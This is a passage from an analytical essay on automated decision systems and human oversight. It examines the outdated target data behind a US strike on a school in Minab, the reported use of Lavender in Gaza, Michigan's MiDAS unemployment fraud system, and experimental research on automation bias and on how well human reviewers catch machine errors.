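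The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images showed that the watchtowers had been removed and that the building had a new fence, three new public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had also been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that entry to set the coordinates for the strike.

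The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

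Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the entry. A reviewer who checks the same database as the last one will find the same answer. Suppose three people check a target and each would miss one outdated entry in ten. If they use separate sources, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they all rely on one record, they will tend to miss the same entries, and the second and third checks will add almost nothing. Just Security makes this point about the lawyers, whose review could not have exposed an error in the data they received.

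In a separate, optional check called target vetting, analysts test the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether commanders asked for it, though a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that senior commanders also ignored more direct warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran. The anonymous officials CNN cited said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If they are right, the case resembles Robodebt, because the deployer knew about the weakness before the harm and went ahead. But nobody has published the warnings, and one that named this compound would matter much more than one that only said old data is unreliable,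 which everyone involved presumably knew.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, as saying that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said that people there already knew the list was out of date, so the error was older than the cuts. It is unclear whether a larger office would have found this school in time.

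Experts commissioned by the United Nations concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. This fits the account of the outdated entry well, since a missile working as designed hits the coordinates it was given. The White House rejected the experts' report.

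It is unclear whether anyone had a chance to correct the mistake before the later missiles hit. At least two missiles struck the school, and accounts differ on how far apart. A teacher who survived said less than a minute, in an interview included in the strike record of Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths. Others said the principal moved children to a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Just Security leaves open whether officers knew the outcome of the first strike before they released the later missiles. If the teacher is right about the timing, they probably didn't know.

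The military learned of the strike quickly but responded slowly. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. An officer from outside Central Command investigated and submitted findings in April. By early July, according to The Jerusalem Post, military leaders had still not ordered the full intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike, and Central Command was restricting access to witness accounts. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. But commanders were still choosing targets and could have used the findings.

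O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. So about 12,000 came after the military had reason to suspect its target data was out of date.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details within a month.

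### How many people died

Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a figure of at least 175, which Human Rights Watch repeats. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official total to 156 after further investigation. That total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus.

Airwars puts the death toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The UN experts counted more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

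The agreement between these later counts is reassuring because Airwars looks for independent sources for each name rather than simply accepting a government's list. The early figures were probably too high because the explosions left many bodies that could not be identified without DNA tests. Most reports of 165 or 175 deaths date from the first weeks.

### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Suspicion first fell on Claude, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing in public about military uses of AI just before the war. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and that the analysts had either missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school or failed to enter them in the database.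 A closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but that is true only of a system that looks at fresh evidence. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took the old entry from the DIA's database without checking it, in which case it may have made an existing error look better supported by analysis than it was. The same article reports that officials have described a role for AI as unlikely.

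The military had software that could have exposed the error. According to Albergotti's sources, it can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Staff ordinarily used it after a reviewer had noticed something odd, but a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to be suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone requested this check for Minab. Running it on every fixed target would have taken computing time and produced false alarms, but it would not have depended on someone becoming suspicious first.

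Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and considers the question of whether AI took part a distraction. History supports her view, since militaries made targeting errors long before they had Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map. She attributes two later American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021, to people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they expected.

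Later reports have been more critical of the technology. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that investigators had cited over-reliance on AI as a cause. According to O'Connor, the causes that US officials have given to several news organisations include over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People made the false entry years before the war. Officers may have checked it less carefully because they trusted Maven, the system that delivered it, or because Maven had given them so many targets. "Over-reliance" could mean either, and the remedies differ. If officers trusted Maven's output too much, they need to see the age and source of each entry, but if they had no time to check, they need fewer targets or more reviewers.

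The September reports deserve somewhat more weight than the March ones, because investigators had by then questioned the people involved. Some of Albergotti's sources were former officials reasoning from how the military usually works. But anonymous summaries of an unpublished investigation can't establish how an officer used a particular screen, and people with reasons to protect a commander, a programme or a supplier may have chosen what to leak. Logs showing who opened the Minab entry, when, and for how long would be much better evidence.

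This case more clearly meets the test for misjudgment. The deployer had a note from its own analyst saying that the building had changed, and no one has shown that Maven did anything its builders had not intended. This would be a deployer's misjudgment even if Maven turned out to have had no part in it.

### How long a reviewer has for each target

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of reviewers and the date they started, neither of which is public, but critics of Maven often cite it alone. The table is an illustration that uses 1,000 targets and invented staffing numbers.

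| Reviewers | When they work | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One 12-hour shift on the day | 14 minutes |
| 100 | One 12-hour shift on the day | 72 minutes |
| 20 | 8 hours a day for the 30 days before | 4.8 hours |

Suppose a proper check takes an hour, including a look at current images and a search of public sources. Twenty people could then check only 240 of the 1,000 targets on the day itself, but they could comfortably check all of them if they began a month earlier.

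The school was a fixed site next to a base that the Americans had known about for years. So the pace of the first day can't by itself explain why nobody checked it. (It may explain more about later strikes. About 12,000 further targets in a month is roughly 410 a day, and officers could not have prepared them all before the war.)

A deployer short of reviewers could also check the riskiest entries first. If 200 of the 1,000 targets rested on images more than five years old, 17 people could review them in a single shift, spending an hour on each. The school's entry would probably have been among them, since the New York Times reported that its images were seven years old. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

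Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that no one will check the results of a strike, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking afterward can protect people near later targets, though it is too late for those already hit.

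### Lavender in Gaza

There are no official findings on the use of AI to select targets in Israel's war in Gaza. The most detailed account is the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army approved wide use of its lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that the army often bombed people at home, and that it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians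 for a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that some such tool existed, and their dispute is about what officers did with it.

If the officers' figures are right and the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Confirming that the target was a man would catch a few mistakes, such as a phone that had passed to a man's wife, but it would not catch the most important error, which was listing a civilian man as a militant.

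These figures are weaker evidence than the Aegis recordings. Six officers who agree are better evidence than one, and the military's denial doesn't settle what individual units did. But the officers saw only parts of a large operation, and outsiders can't check the sample behind the 90% figure. Being on the list also didn't mean that the army attacked the person, so the 3,700 figure can't be converted into a number of deaths.

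### The duty to verify and the Pentagon's own rules

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security and Human Rights Watch treat this duty as customary law, which binds all states. American targeting doctrine also requires officers to use current data and not simply accept an inherited target entry. These requirements apply whether a person or a computer proposed the target.

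"Feasible" leaves room for judgment because it depends on the time and resources available. The captain of the *Vincennes* had a few minutes in the middle of a battle. The planners of the Minab attack had a fixed building, years of images and no need to attack at a particular minute. Just Security therefore doubts that relying on a years-old entry could meet the standard.

Punishing anyone is harder. Just Security argues that the usual international standard for a war crime requires intent, which a database error would lack, and suggests that an American court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. The UN experts went further in a report that is not legally binding, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

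The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval, and the exemption seems to cover the way the military uses Aegis and Patriot.

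The directive would have made little difference at Minab. A Tomahawk cruise missile flying to coordinates that officers have chosen does not select its own target, so the directive's senior review would not apply. Maven influences the earlier step, when officers choose the coordinates. A government can therefore keep a person in charge of every launch and still let software determine much of what that person sees.

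The civilian-harm programme addressed the problem more directly. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, partly by using AI. Crootof reports that the Pentagon then hired about 166 people across the department. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. That finding supports putting effort into identifying targets, but it doesn't show how many deaths the programme prevented.

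Crootof writes that under Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in 2025, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. Associated Press describes the main office as drastically reduced, so some of it may remain. The legal duty to verify has not changed, but fewer people now work on the lists that help officers fulfil it.

The United States also has no rule that forces a pause after a disaster, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, which calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account. The pause need not cover the whole war, and commanders would object if it did, because the enemy would keep fighting while they audited a database. After Minab, Central Command could have paused only strikes on fixed sites whose database entries nobody had checked against recent images, and allowed each strike once someone had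 checked the entry.

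## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors: experiments and a comparison from Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that could flag a benefit claimant, determine that she had committed fraud and start collecting a penalty without anyone at the agency looking at her case. Staff took part in some decisions but not others, and the agency later re-examined both kinds. This allows a rare comparison of real decisions with and without *human review*, in which a person checks an automated decision and can change it before it takes effect. The figures seem to favour review strongly, but their meaning depends on what the staff did in these cases.

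### Why Michigan bought the system

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Its mainframe was 30 years old, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The replacement cost about $44 million, and the agency planned to use it to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

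Another, less usual aim of the project was to change the agency's culture. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor on the project, recommended automation for this purpose because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud and thought the consequences too harsh. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes this recommendation in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued in a lawsuit by five claimants. CSG regarded the staff's reluctance as a problem to fix. It may have let some fraudsters go, but it was also a check on false accusations.

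### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misstatement or omission that led to an overpayment. MiDAS could find signs of an overpayment but could not establish intent.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which a person had claimed benefits. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Like Robodebt's averaging of annual pay, this could make people appear to have earned wages in weeks when they had no work.

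MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. If she chose "I needed the money", the software recorded intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question. It did the same if she replied that someone else had filed her claim or reported for her.

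Failing to reply also counted as intent to defraud. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post, and many never saw the questions. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so letters went to addresses that people had left long ago. Emails told claimants to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud. The federal Department of Labor found that most of the fraud determinations it examined resulted from a missing reply.

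The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment and interest at 1% a month. The agency billed one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and the state could then take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### The penalty fund and the settlements

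Penalties went into a state account that grew quickly. Charette reports that it rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, and other writers have repeated this. The official figures tell a slower story. Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a briefing for Michigan's legislature, gives these amounts in millions of dollars:

| Year ending in September | Revenue | Spending | Balance |
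|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2013 (just before MiDAS) | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2014 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2015 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2016 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |

The $3 million balance dates from two years before the launch. Revenue rose by only 10% in the first year of MiDAS and climbed steeply later. In that first year, the balance grew mainly because the agency spent so little of it. The account also receives penalties from employers, and Gielczyk writes that nobody knows how much of the increase came from wrongly accused people. Still, the state was gaining money from the findings while others paid for the errors in them. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the legislature took $10 million from the fund in late 2016 to help balance the state budget.

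The agency's own staff had warned it about the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who headed its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had listened. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Both accounts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, which adds that it is unclear which director Geskey advised.

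By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action settlement added $20 million, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Few of the accused could share in it because a 2019 ruling limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*). Bridge Michigan puts their number at just over 3,000, which works out at roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. By the time the settlement was approved, some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

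The five claimants' own lawsuit was less successful. The trial judge found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures were unfair but refused to let the five represent everyone, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Sutton (2023), ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Kohl, who represented some of the accused, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency was still collecting from people who had missed the deadline to appeal. Michigan has since cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

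### What the re-examination found

Only about 7% of the fraud findings were appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports from a state audit that judges upheld just 8% of those. That was a bad sign, but people who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than people who don't, and the other 92% included findings that judges only modified or sent back.

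The agency then reviewed the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the findings. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases the state reviewed turned out not to be fraud. The agency classed these cases as fully automated at the time, so they were not a sample of all the findings. If all of them are among the 40,195, the reversal rate for the rest of that group was about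 74%. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the error rate considerably.

A reversal also doesn't mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most claimants whose cases were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The error was still serious, because the finding of intent multiplied their bills by five.

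### Why 85% against 44% does not measure review

Human review may not explain why the error rate was roughly half as high in the cases that staff handled, because the agency did not choose those cases at random. Some reached staff because an employer had written in to object, for example, and such cases may be more likely to involve real fraud. If 56% of the cases that staff handled were fraudulent to begin with, staff could have approved every accusation without reading it, and 44% would still have been wrong.

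Staff could also have caught many errors that the figures don't show, because the figures include only the accusations staff let through, not how many flags they dismissed. Imagine 1,000 flags, of which 850 are wrong, as in the automated group. If staff keep all 150 correct flags and 118 of the wrong ones, 44% of the remaining accusations are wrong, although staff have caught 86% of the errors. The rate would also be 44% if staff caught no errors and 44% of the flags they received were wrong. The agency could have produced a clean comparison by sending a random sample of flags to staff and leaving the rest to the program.

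It is unclear which cases involved staff and which the computer program decided automatically. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described about 30,000 cases in January 2017 as having involved both staff and contact with the claimant. By August, the agency counted 22,589 cases with staff involvement. In court papers, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of all its fraud findings might have been automatic, but by its August count, the program had decided 64% of the findings the agency reviewed.

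The lawsuit shows that staff "involvement" could consist only of clicking a box to record that no reply had come. One claimant, Hyon Pak, had filled in paper questionnaires in 2012. In December 2014 an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the cases, and about four hours later the software closed them as fraud. An agency employee nevertheless testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

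Even when staff made the decision, they used the same logic trees as the software and often the same wage data. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases involving staff and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of these reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. Reversals for all other reasons, such as the agency finally reaching the claimant and learning something new, made up only 13% of the cases reviewed.

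So most of the errors that staff are known to have let through came from one bad input. Even an attentive, sceptical examiner who saw $500 a week on her screen could not have known, without asking the employer, that the figure was an average of busy weeks and empty ones. This differs from automation bias, because she had no contrary evidence to overlook. To measure automation bias, researchers have to make the right answer available to people and see whether they use it.

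### When the right answer is on the screen

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simple flight simulator to test whether people catch a computer's errors. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half of them had help from a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the instruments were always right.

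When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had its help responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it and they had learned in training what to look for.

*Automation*, a report from the same research programme, found that people with an aid did modestly better than people without one on the events that the aid handled properly. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. If people with an aid respond correctly to 99% of the events it announces (an invented figure) and 59% of those it misses, they beat the 97% achieved by people without an aid only if the aid misses fewer than one event in 20.

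In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but had no effect on how often they missed events, perhaps because a wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to question. For a benefits agency, this suggests that warning reviewers about false accusations could help, but would do little for the cases the software never flags.

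Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error in airline pilots on simulated flights, so the errors aren't limited to students. Telling some pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, which is a good reason to trust a system's log over a reviewer's memory, including in Pak's case.

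The effect in medicine can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

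Language models can make errors harder to catch because they give fluent reasons with their answers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice, but they still had to notice when it was wrong. Those who received the altered advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

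### When a person and a machine do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

Two of their examples show why. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they reached only 69%, since people who are poor at the task are also poor at telling when to overrule the AI. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, because the people knew birds well enough to recognise which of the AI's answers to reject. Across the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people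 were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when people were worse. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

More recent trials with doctors are somewhat more encouraging. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored much higher than either group. Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a system designed for collaboration, which showed where its assessment agreed with the doctor's and where it differed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary references. The design of the interaction therefore seems to matter, and a poor result with one interface doesn't show that human review fails in general.

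A deeper problem with applying these results to irreversible decisions is that nearly all of the experiments measure accuracy, which treats every error alike. Suppose software accuses 1,000 people, of whom 700 are guilty. A reviewer clears 150 of the 300 innocent people but also clears 200 of the guilty. Accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, so in an experiment she would appear to have made things worse, even though she halved the number of innocent people who face a penalty. If a wrongful penalty does lasting harm and the agency can reopen a missed case later, her review was well worth having. Deployers should therefore examine how reviewers affect the harmful errors in particular, and should not reject review merely because the software is more accurate on average.

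### Reviewers who defer less than expected

Not every study finds that people defer to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) asked participants to decide whether a school should keep a teacher. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information in the file gave reason to doubt it. In all three experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

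In the second experiment, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow negative advice when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, although people often cite the study as showing that officials defer selectively. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had recently made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials may still show the pattern in the future or in countries without such a scandal.

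The study found no automation bias, which suggests that deference need not increase when an agency replaces an expert's advice with software's. But participants might have trusted both sources too much, so the finding doesn't show that the agency's reviewers will catch errors.

People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Reviewers who react this way would often overrule the software, sometimes wrongly, and an agency could mistake their overrides for careful review.

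Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, suggest that both reactions occur, but in different people. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent. Because the participants were members of the public rather than officers, the study is better evidence of how knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained crew would misidentify an aircraft. It also suggests that a short introductory course could leave reviewers at the level of knowledge where people trust AI most.

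The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who choose which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Software showed staff a risk score for each report, and for a time a fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overruling the software could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's report and the family's records. Michigan's examiners had much less to compare, since they often saw only an averaged wage.

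### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why even a capable reviewer may get worse over time. In the industrial plants she described, engineers automated whatever they could because they considered operators unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and they also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

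Both jobs are harder than the old one. An operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than average. But her skill fades because the machine does the routine work that used to keep her in practice. The first generation of operators can draw on skills they learned before automation, which their successors may never have learned.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no good way to judge whether a given decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

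Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence that doctors' skills fade after they start using AI. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations *without* the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the months afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

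People can stop paying attention even faster. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described testing the company's Autopilot in 2016. He presumably knew the system's limits better than almost any customer, but he became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

Michigan replaced its unemployment computer system in November 2026. In *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, Briscoe (2026) reports that state leaders want to automate standard procedures so that staff can give complex claims more attention. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it is also the division of labour Bainbridge warned about. An examiner who sees only complex claims may gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Having staff decide a share of ordinary claims from scratch would keep them in practice, though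 it would reduce the savings.

### What makes review work better

Experiments on automated aids have found three ways in which people follow a wrong output. Some never check the other evidence, some check it but explain away the conflict, and others look directly at the contradictory reading without taking it in. More time helps mainly with the first, so it is necessary for good review but often not sufficient.

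Independent information probably matters most. The contrast between Allegheny County and Michigan suggests this, as do the flight simulator experiments, where a second person looking at the same screen added nothing. For a wage-based fraud flag, independent information means the employer's weekly payroll or a conversation with the claimant. This costs more than a second signature, but an agency that can't afford it for every case could at least require it before any finding of intent, because such a finding multiplies the damage.

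Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar ways of making people think first on 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them least. But in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues also did no better when they went first. The method is therefore better suited to decisions where wrongly following the machine does permanent harm and wrongly ignoring it causes only a delay.

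A reviewer also needs to see errors often enough to keep expecting them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for specific objects, roughly as airport staff do with luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reducing a system's error rate from 10% to 1% is good, but the reviewer may then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

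Some airports deal with this by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images, and a deployer can similarly plant files with known errors. Suppose an examiner checks 500 decisions a week and the software gets 1% of them wrong, so she meets five errors. If the agency adds 45 files with known errors, she will meet 50 in 545 files, or about one in 11. If she catches 36 of the 45, the agency also learns that she catches roughly 80% of errors of that kind. The agency must make sure that no planted decision takes effect, and it can't use the exercise to learn about kinds of error it hasn't thought of. An agency that planted only arithmetic mistakes would not have discovered the problem with averaged wages.

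Without a check like this, deployers tend to rely on how often reviewers overrule the machine, which is a poor guide to how well it works. Charette describes an automated disability rating system at the US veterans' agency that awarded considerably more than human raters would have, yet staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in an experiment have little to lose by disagreeing with a computer. An examiner who clears a claimant may have to explain herself if the claimant later proves to be a fraudster, while nobody will ask why she agreed with a system that her managers bought. In Michigan, a contractor had recommended automation to overcome staff reluctance to find fraud. Experiments with volunteers can hardly reproduce this pressure to agree with the system, and making some pilots formally accountable in a simulator creates far less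 of it. Real stakes could also make reviewers more careful, since a doctor has to face her patient, unlike a student reading invented cases.

The experiments also leave out quotas and fatigue. Most sessions last an hour or two, and participants seldom face a backlog or a supervisor who counts finished files. A reviewer in her third year of approving the same kind of decision may be much less attentive than any of the participants.

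Errors are also unusually common in experiments, because researchers need enough of them to measure. The doctors in Pakistan met planted errors in half of their cases. If people miss so many errors when errors are that frequent, they will probably miss a larger share when the machine is wrong once in 500 files. But researchers often design planted errors to be plausible, and some real errors are absurd enough for anyone to notice. Cole, another of the Michigan claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so the accusation may not have been false, but an examiner with a few minutes to review the file could have noticed that hardly anyone's wages are that uniform.

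## Whether overconfidence is the cause: studies of the people who decide to deploy

Researchers have rarely asked deployers, before a launch, how often they expect an automated system to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared forecasts with outcomes for finance executives, software projects and programmers.

### Executives' forecasts

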